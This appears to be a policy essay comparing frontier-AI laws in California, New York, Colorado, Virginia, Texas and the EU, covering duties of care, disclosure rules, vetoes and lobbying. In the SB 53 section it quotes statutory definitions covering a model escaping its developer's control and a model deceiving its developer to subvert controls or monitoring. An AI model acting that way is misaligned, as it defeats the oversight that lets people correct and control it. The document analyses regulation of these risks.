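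This is a good answer to the claim that reasonable care was an impossible test, but it is less convincing as an argument that the bill changed little. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused the harm, and both are hard to show when a criminal misuses a product. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, but Anthropic argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse. No court had to accept that argument, and the bill would have largely settled the question.

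The bill would also have added public enforcement. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction before anyone was harmed, whereas negligence suits normally come afterward. The safety framework, test records and audit reports would have given a court evidence that an injured person might struggle to obtain.

AI developers in California were still subject to a broad, ordinary duty of care after the veto in September 2024. SB 1047 would have expressly preserved other legal duties and remedies, and these remained in place without it. But no statute explained how the duty of care applied to catastrophic misuse of a model.

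### Other explanations for the veto

Many of the bill's supporters rejected Newsom's stated reasons and blamed lobbying. Industry did lobby hard. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reported that the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations had urged him to veto the bill, and one of the sponsors attributed the veto to wealthy opponents. This shows that companies wanted a veto, but not that their lobbying caused it. Newsom's message does not repeat CalChamber's main arguments about vague reporting duties and liability for other people's misuse, and his suggestion that small models might need regulation is unlikely to have been an industry request. Lobbyists could still have influenced him even though he gave different reasons in public.

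Opposition from members of Congress gave Newsom political cover, since he could veto a Democratic senator's bill without standing alone in his party. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) noted the criticism from prominent Democrats in the weeks before his decision. It is unknown whether this criticism changed his mind. Some people also suspected that Newsom, often discussed as a future presidential candidate, wanted to keep the goodwill of technology donors. The evidence is circumstantial, in that he had a motive and the veto was consistent with it.

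Public opinion does not explain the veto well. Polls by groups that favoured the bill found large majorities for it, including about 70 percent of Californians in a late August poll. The Chamber of Commerce published a poll with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, but its question included a statement that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Neither side's polling is neutral, but none of it suggests that voters were pressing for a veto.

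Newsom may simply have disliked the bill. A month before the veto, Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported that he had said he did not want to overregulate the state's AI industry. Near the start of his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also announced that he would work on AI safeguards with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. These facts are consistent with Newsom already being sceptical and listening to experts who shared his doubts, and they are better documented than any private pressure.

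In 2025 the governor signed SB 53, which also leaves out small models but drops the strictest duties of SB 1047. This suggests that the scope of SB 1047 mattered less to him in 2024, and the strictness of its duties more, than he implied in his veto message, although he may also have changed his mind about compute thresholds by then.

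## How did safety duties become disclosure laws in California and New York?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to help the state work out guardrails for AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on particular bills. It offered eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify", none of which calls for a duty of care or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

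They argue for transparency because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but the industry has no settled norms about what to publish. If companies must disclose how they test their models and what they find, customers can compare them, outside experts can look for gaps, and legislators have evidence for later laws. As a historical warning, the report cites the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it.

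A company can only disclose what it knows, though, and it may not fully understand the risks of its own model. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, quoted the report's statement that transparency "is not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it". Bommasani and colleagues also wanted third parties to evaluate models, because outsiders are independent of the developer, far more numerous than its own testers, and more varied in background. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of incidents after a model's release.

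The report is also relevant to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised the governor, counted simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They did not think the state had to wait for accidents, but they treated missing information as a central problem, and a disclosure law is the obvious remedy.

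### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, after the report came out, he rewrote it to focus on disclosure. The Senate's first vote, 37 to 0, came before that change, so it is weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed on 29 September.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

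Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the "system card" that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

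The definition of catastrophic risk combines numbers with a list of causes. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something in the same way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
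- escapes the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, and it doesn't count falls in share prices as damage. The second item also excludes cyberattacks in which a person directs the model throughout. The July draft had covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so the legislature narrowed the list on this point.

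Large developers must write, publish and follow the safety framework described earlier. One of its ten topics is internal use, meaning a company's own use of a model, possibly long before the public sees it. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, so the public will not learn from them whether a developer has found serious risks in an unreleased model.

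The duty to report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", where this "results in death or bodily injury". (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and exfiltration means copying them out of the company's systems.)
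2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A developer losing control of a frontier model, if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. A model deceiving its developer in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring" it works under. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count, and the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

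Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the company would not have to report the theft under this definition. The 24-hour deadline would not apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft matters because someone with full control of a stolen model can train away any safeguards it still has.

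The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. If an employee sues and proves that such a report contributed to retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Most of this section does not protect engineers who work on something other than safety, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

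The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The San Francisco Public Press listed only five companies that the law would cover (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), and for most of them the share is far smaller.

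### What California removed, and who asked

SB 53 was at its strongest in July, after the Assembly's privacy committee had added to it, most importantly by requiring a yearly third-party audit. Bennett, who wrote the committee's analysis, compared a law without one to a teacher letting students grade their own exams. Because few firms could yet do such audits, the requirement would not have started until 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following its safety framework and whether the framework was clear enough for anyone to draw conclusions from it.

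Amendments in late August and on 5 September then weakened the bill. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists the changes since July. The main ones were these:

| Subject | After the July amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Safety framework | Describes testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics |
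| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
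| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Liability for harm had disappeared earlier. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, but even the July draft of SB 53 provided only for fines on companies that broke the bill's duties, with higher fines if a violation put lives in danger. The legislature did make the law stricter in one respect, lowering the number of casualties required for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 in the draft to more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had told Wiener that 100 seemed like a lot.

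The committee said the cuts addressed "opposition concerns" but did not say whose concern led to which cut. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested individual edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer. His communications director said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

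The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote publicly to Wiener in September to thank him for changing how much detail the framework needed. They had evidently wanted that change, and it may turn out to be the most important one. But they still objected to the $1 million fine as excessive for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. The July amendments had allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, but the final law gives companies no such period.

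The same trade groups opposed basing duties on a company's size, quoting a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that revenue thresholds can miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The legislature still raised the revenue threshold fivefold. So industry opposition as a whole explains much of the weakening, but the trade groups did not dictate the final text. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits.

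Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. That is partly true, since the law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some of the people who could expose them. But it does not require anyone outside a company to check that company's claims. It also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and gives the state no express right to see the redacted text.

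### What New York's legislature passed

In June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. The passed text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centred on a conduct duty. Under the heading "Transparency requirements", it barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment.

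Both duties were broad standards, and in one respect they were less precise than SB 1047. That bill listed four factors for judges to use in deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and required a state agency to issue guidance. The RAISE Act defined "critical harm" closely but did not explain how to decide whether a risk of it was unreasonable. The RAISE Act was also easier to enforce before a disaster, because New York's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation without showing that anyone had been hurt.

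The Future of Privacy Forum lists this ban under "strict liability", which is misleading. Strict liability normally means that a company must pay for harm no matter how careful it was, whereas the RAISE Act would have allowed a company to deploy a model that posed some risk, as long as the risk was reasonable.

The definition of critical harm also protected developers when somebody else misused a model. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A terrorist attack is rarely a probable consequence of releasing a general-purpose model, even when it is a foreseeable possibility. The ban might therefore have covered fewer cases of misuse than it first appears to.

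The bill New York's legislature passed contains neither yearly audits nor whistleblower protection, though some accounts say it does. Bennett cited the supposed audit requirement as a reason to add one in California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, both provisions were in earlier drafts, so legislators had already dropped part of the bill before the governor considered it.

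### How Hochul rewrote it

Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December. Her opening proposal replaced the entire text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to a draft reported by City & State (2025). The sponsors had said they wanted a stronger law than California's. In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, one person familiar with the talks said that signing the bill on those terms would be little different from vetoing it.

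The two sides settled on California's text with some additions, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace it. The legislature passed the replacement, a chapter amendment, in March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Newsom had complained mostly about scope, but Hochul's concern was at least partly precision. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had a point, because the bill did not specify where a reasonable risk became an unreasonable one.

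But if vagueness was the problem, she could have asked for a definition, a list of factors, or an agency with the power to issue guidance on the ban. The amendment deleted the ban instead. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) is more specific about what companies must write down and when they must report, but it no longer sets a requirement for how safe a model has to be before release.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
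|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; use appropriate safeguards; publish a safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Scope: models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model distilled from one of these for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications by the developer |
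| Scope: companies | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | All developers of those models; most duties and the main fines only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Scope: harms | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
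| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office receiving reports | Attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Lawsuits | Attorney general, for fines and court orders | Attorney general, for fines |

The change narrowed the law's scope in some ways and widened it in others. The amended law no longer mentions distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it learns similar abilities. Distillation can take much less computing power, and a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is now outside the law. A startup that spends $200 million on training but has little revenue has to report incidents but no longer has to publish a safety framework. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations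 is now covered even if the training cost less than $100 million.

New York's amended law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. The bill as passed required a company to report stolen weights, an unauthorised use or a critical failure of its controls if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so companies in either state don't have to report a theft of weights that has not yet injured anyone.

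City & State (2025) described the legislators as winning only a handful of changes to strengthen Hochul's proposal. The differences between the final law and SB 53 suggest what those changes were. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's 15 days, and it starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. Large developers must register with the new office, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs. They need the office's agreement to report their internal risk assessments less often than every three months. The office can also write regulations, and DWT points out that California gave its agency no comparable power. But New York did not copy California's whistleblower section.

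The amended law still contains a ban on deployment, but it is now tied to registration and payment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current registration and has paid its share of the costs. This applies even if the model is safe, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. If a developer doesn't file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

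Technology companies had lobbied hard for changes. The industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the bill in the legislature and then pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran a three-month campaign on the bill and donated to Hochul's re-election. Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her, according to The American Prospect.

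It is unclear how much of the rewrite this explains. Sources told Transformer that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had asked, and that the association preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Once SB 53 was law, Hochul also had an existing text to work from, and she could defend using it because companies operating in both states would have fewer conflicting duties. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the signed deal for that reason. On 11 December, during the negotiations, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, which may have made a law that differed from California's look riskier.

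### How much of the conduct duty is left?

The main duty left in both states' laws is that a large developer must follow its own safety framework or risk a fine. Before these laws, the big developers had published frameworks voluntarily and could drop them when a competitor got ahead. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that companies would face growing pressure to drop them, and that a legal duty would help them resist it.

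How much this duty achieves depends on what each company writes in its framework. Suppose one company's framework says, "We will not release a model that scores above 50 percent on our biological weapons test until two outside laboratories have confirmed that its safeguards work." Another's says, "We consider the results of appropriate assessments when deciding whether to release a model." If the first company's model scores 60 percent and the company releases it after only one outside laboratory has checked it, the attorney general can prove a violation with a few documents. If the second company released the same model with no outside check, the attorney general would have to show that the company never considered its assessment results.

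The first company has in effect written itself a narrow rule, while the second has written a standard that hardly restrains anything. The law fines only the first for releasing the model, so a cautious lawyer might advise any developer to promise less.

Some provisions discourage this. Because a large developer has to publish and justify any material change to its framework, journalists, employees and rivals can see what it dropped. Both laws also let the attorney general seek a fine from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a page of generalities may not qualify, because it arguably does not describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read SB 53 as prescribing no particular standards and requiring companies only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.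 A California court that followed this reading would accept a thin framework as long as it addressed every topic.

New York's attorney general would have a better case. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California asks how the company "approaches" it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" probably matter more, because they give the attorney general grounds to reject a vague document. The new office could also define in its regulations what a detailed answer contains. But its express powers are to carry out the Act and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. A regulation that set a minimum level of safety would go beyond those requirements, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge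 it in court.

Neither Act fines a company for the harm its model does. If a model helped kill hundreds of people, its developer would owe nothing under either Act as long as it had followed its framework, even a weak one, made no misleading statements and reported the incident on time. The victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which both Acts leave in place. A court could then ask whether the developer was careless in writing the framework.

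## Why did Colorado repeal its broad AI law before it took effect?

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 addressed discrimination in decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, not catastrophic risk, and most of the businesses it covered had never trained an AI model. Its history still matters for frontier AI bills because Colorado, unlike California, enacted a duty of care for AI. In May 2026, before that duty took effect, the legislature replaced it with duties to notify people and explain decisions to them.

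### What the 2024 law required

The law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about someone or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions included hiring, school admissions, housing, lending, insurance and health care. If a hospital bought software to rank nurses' job applications, both the software company, as the "developer", and the hospital, as the "deployer", had duties.

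The law's central duty was a broad standard. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", according to Plural's summary of the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Deployers had a similar duty. Algorithmic discrimination meant, roughly, any use of an AI system that led to unlawful treatment or results that disadvantaged people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. A company could violate this duty without intending to discriminate. The definition exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, an exception that xAI later challenged in court.

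Like SB 1047, Colorado's law added narrow rules to its standard. The law required deployers to have a risk management programme. They also had to complete an impact assessment, a written study of what a system was for and whom it might harm, every year and within 90 days of a modification, HR Dive reported. A deployer that discovered discrimination by its system had 90 days to notify Colorado's attorney general, according to a summary published by the New Mexico Legislature. Deployers had to tell people when AI was making a consequential decision about them, and offer an appeal.

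The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave a company that followed these requirements, and any rules the attorney general issued, a "rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care. The hospital in the example could have relied on its programme, assessments and notices, and the attorney general would have needed evidence that it had been careless anyway. If the hospital's own assessment had shown the software ranking older nurses lower for no good reason, and it had kept using the software, the presumption might not have protected it.

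Separately, recognised frameworks, such as NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, served as a benchmark for judging a deployer's risk programme. A company that followed one also had a defence if it had found and fixed its own violation. Colorado's duty of care was therefore less open-ended than the one in SB 1047, which gave companies no such presumption.

### A signature "with reservations"

The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, although the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it. In his signing letter, he worried that it would hold back innovation and asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before they were due to take effect in February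 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

Unlike Hochul with New York's RAISE Act, Polis signed without an agreed replacement, so the law he disliked would take effect unless legislators acted.

Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the law in the regular session of 2025. Governor Polis then called a special session, partly for this purpose, but legislators could agree only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026. One recurring dispute was whether the company that made a discriminatory system or the company that used it should be liable.

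Leading Democrats were among the law's critics. News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists five besides Polis who had raised similar concerns, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office alone could enforce the law. Polis also supported a Republican attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

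President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws added federal pressure. Colorado's was the only state law the order named, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. On 17 March 2026, a working group set up by Governor Polis proposed a replacement that dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risks, and relied on notices to consumers instead. The governor's office said that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

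### What the court ordered

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would make developers abandon objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that deployers would adjust their systems to remove disparities between groups, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

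Most of these objections have little to do with whether the duty was a standard or a rule. If Colorado had instead adopted a narrow rule requiring every hiring tool to select men and women at rates within 10 percent of each other, the equal protection objection would probably have been stronger. The due process claim is more closely related to the choice between a standard and a rule, because a law can violate due process by being too vague to follow.

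The court let the Justice Department join the case on the day it asked. A federal statute gives the government an unconditional right to join equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important, so the court's permission does not suggest that the judge agreed with the department's arguments.

The order that suspended enforcement did not decide the merits either. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' joint request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April. Weiser may not begin an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order blocking a law while a case continues). xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the law or its replacement.

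Weiser had also told the court that he would neither write rules nor enforce the law until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking were over, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The court's order is not limited to xAI, so it protects every company the law covers.

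The order also applies to any replacement law passed in the same session. If Weiser adopted final rules on 15 December 2026, for example, xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to ask for an injunction. If the court then ruled on 1 April, Weiser could not act on any violation before 16 April, even though the new law applies to decisions from 1 January. By mid-November 2026, xAI had not asked for the injunction, and the court had granted neither side any relief on the constitutional claims.

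The working group published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the form of the replacement. It probably did weaken the sponsors' bargaining position, since by late April they were defending a law that the attorney general had promised not to enforce. The National Law Review attributes the rewrite partly to the Trump administration, and the executive order did come before the proposal. The day after the order, State Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the original law, predicted a rewrite, and she later sponsored the new bill. But Polis and the industry had wanted changes since 2024.

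### What replaced the duty of care

Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The new law's notices and appeals were already in the 2024 law, so the legislature largely kept the existing disclosure duties and removed the main conduct duty.

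| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notify people and explain adverse decisions |
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one | Automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Deployer's own checks | Risk programme and regular impact assessments | None required; keep records for three years |
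| Human review on appeal | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct a violation |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a letting agency that uses software to score applicants for flats must tell them about the software before using it, but a prominent public notice or a link is enough. If the agency rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to find out which product it used and where the personal data came from.

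If the software had attributed another person's eviction to the applicant, the applicant could have that fact corrected. This right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The applicant could also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the original evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

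The agency could do all this and still use software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants more often. It might then violate Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws, and complying with the new act would not be a defence. In such cases, the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, and makes the developer liable only for uses it intended or contracted for. Colorado businesses still have a duty not to discriminate, but the new act drops the requirement to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

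The new law is broader than the old one in some ways and narrower in others. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, point out that it can cover software that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range, which the old definition of AI did not. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it has no exemption for small organisations. But insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and the main duties do not apply to most health-care decisions. The hospital that ranks nurses' applications is still covered, because the health-care exemption does not include employment.

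### The standards that remain

Whether a deployer owes anyone a notice depends on whether its software "materially influences" a decision. Under the act, this means the output must be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. This test is a standard, and the attorney general may make rules to clarify it.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, a factor was trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so a factor could be nontrivial even if others mattered more. Under the second, a factor was trivial if it was not a "substantial factor", the term from the repealed law.

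Suppose the letting agency's manager sees a low score, calls the applicant's previous landlord, learns of unpaid rent and rejects the application. Under the first definition, the score would probably count as an influence. Under the second, the agency could argue that the landlord's information played a much larger role, so the applicant had no right to an explanation or a review. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the interim draft of 6 October adopted the second definition.

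The right to human review depends on another standard, because a deployer must offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A lender that rejects 100,000 applications a year might argue that it cannot afford enough trained reviewers, even though its customers may need them most. Replacing reasonable care with disclosure made the law less demanding but did not turn it into a set of narrow rules.

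### What critics want changed

EPIC objects to the loss of the duty of care and the testing requirements, and to the exemptions for industries that are likely to use automated decisions. It also criticises the act for not letting individuals sue under it, though the 2024 law did not either. In October 2026 EPIC told the attorney general's office that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. The budget gives some reason to doubt that enforcement will be vigorous. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in its first financial year, assuming the department needed an extra two-fifths of one full-time employee.

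Industry still finds the law too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, told Colorado that the "broad statutory language" left companies uncertain and asked for a threshold closer to California's. California's rules on automated decisions apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

Crenshaw's main objection is to the draft rules' presumption that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matched it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what influenced a manager's thinking, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

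The Chamber wants more precision only in some parts of the rules. It wants companies to disclose categories of data sources instead of the names the draft requires, and it would replace the presumption with a list of factors. Both changes would make the rules less specific. But it also wants a fixed compliance period of at least twelve months, because the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind him. These requests are consistent if the aim is to reduce companies' costs and legal risk.

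### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. Like Colorado's law, it required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it was narrower, mainly covering decisions based principally on AI output with no meaningful human involvement. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, still vetoed it on 24 March. He argued that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would cost jobs and burden startups. He also called it too rigid for a fast-changing industry, which is a complaint about rules more than about standards.

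Texas changed its bill in a different way. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first version, HB 1709, resembled Colorado's law in requiring reasonable care and impact assessments. In March 2025 he introduced HB 149 in its place, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. HB 149 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Showing that a system has worse results for one group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

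HB 149 therefore still regulates conduct, and it applies to companies of every size. It imposes few disclosure duties on private businesses outside health care, though government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. The ban Texas kept covers only deliberate wrongdoing, so an employer that carelessly uses a biased hiring tool does not violate HB 149. The employer also does not have to tell applicants about the tool. Colorado, by contrast, gave up its duty of care but kept its notice requirements.

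## How did the EU pass broad duties and settle the details later?

The EU AI Act imposes the kind of duty that Newsom vetoed in California and Hochul had removed in New York. *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are enough.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text that both must approve. No governor can veto the result, so opponents have to win concessions before the final votes or persuade the EU to amend the law later.

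### From no model rules to two tiers

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses, classing a longer list, including hiring, as high-risk, and placing lighter duties on chatbots. A model that can write poems, rank job applicants and explain chemistry has no single intended use, so it didn't fit the scheme. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha links the later addition of rules for these models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

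The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. National governments had already been discussing general-purpose systems for months. The Council's text extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose, but only once the Commission had passed further legislation adapting those requirements. A company could avoid these requirements if, in good faith, it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

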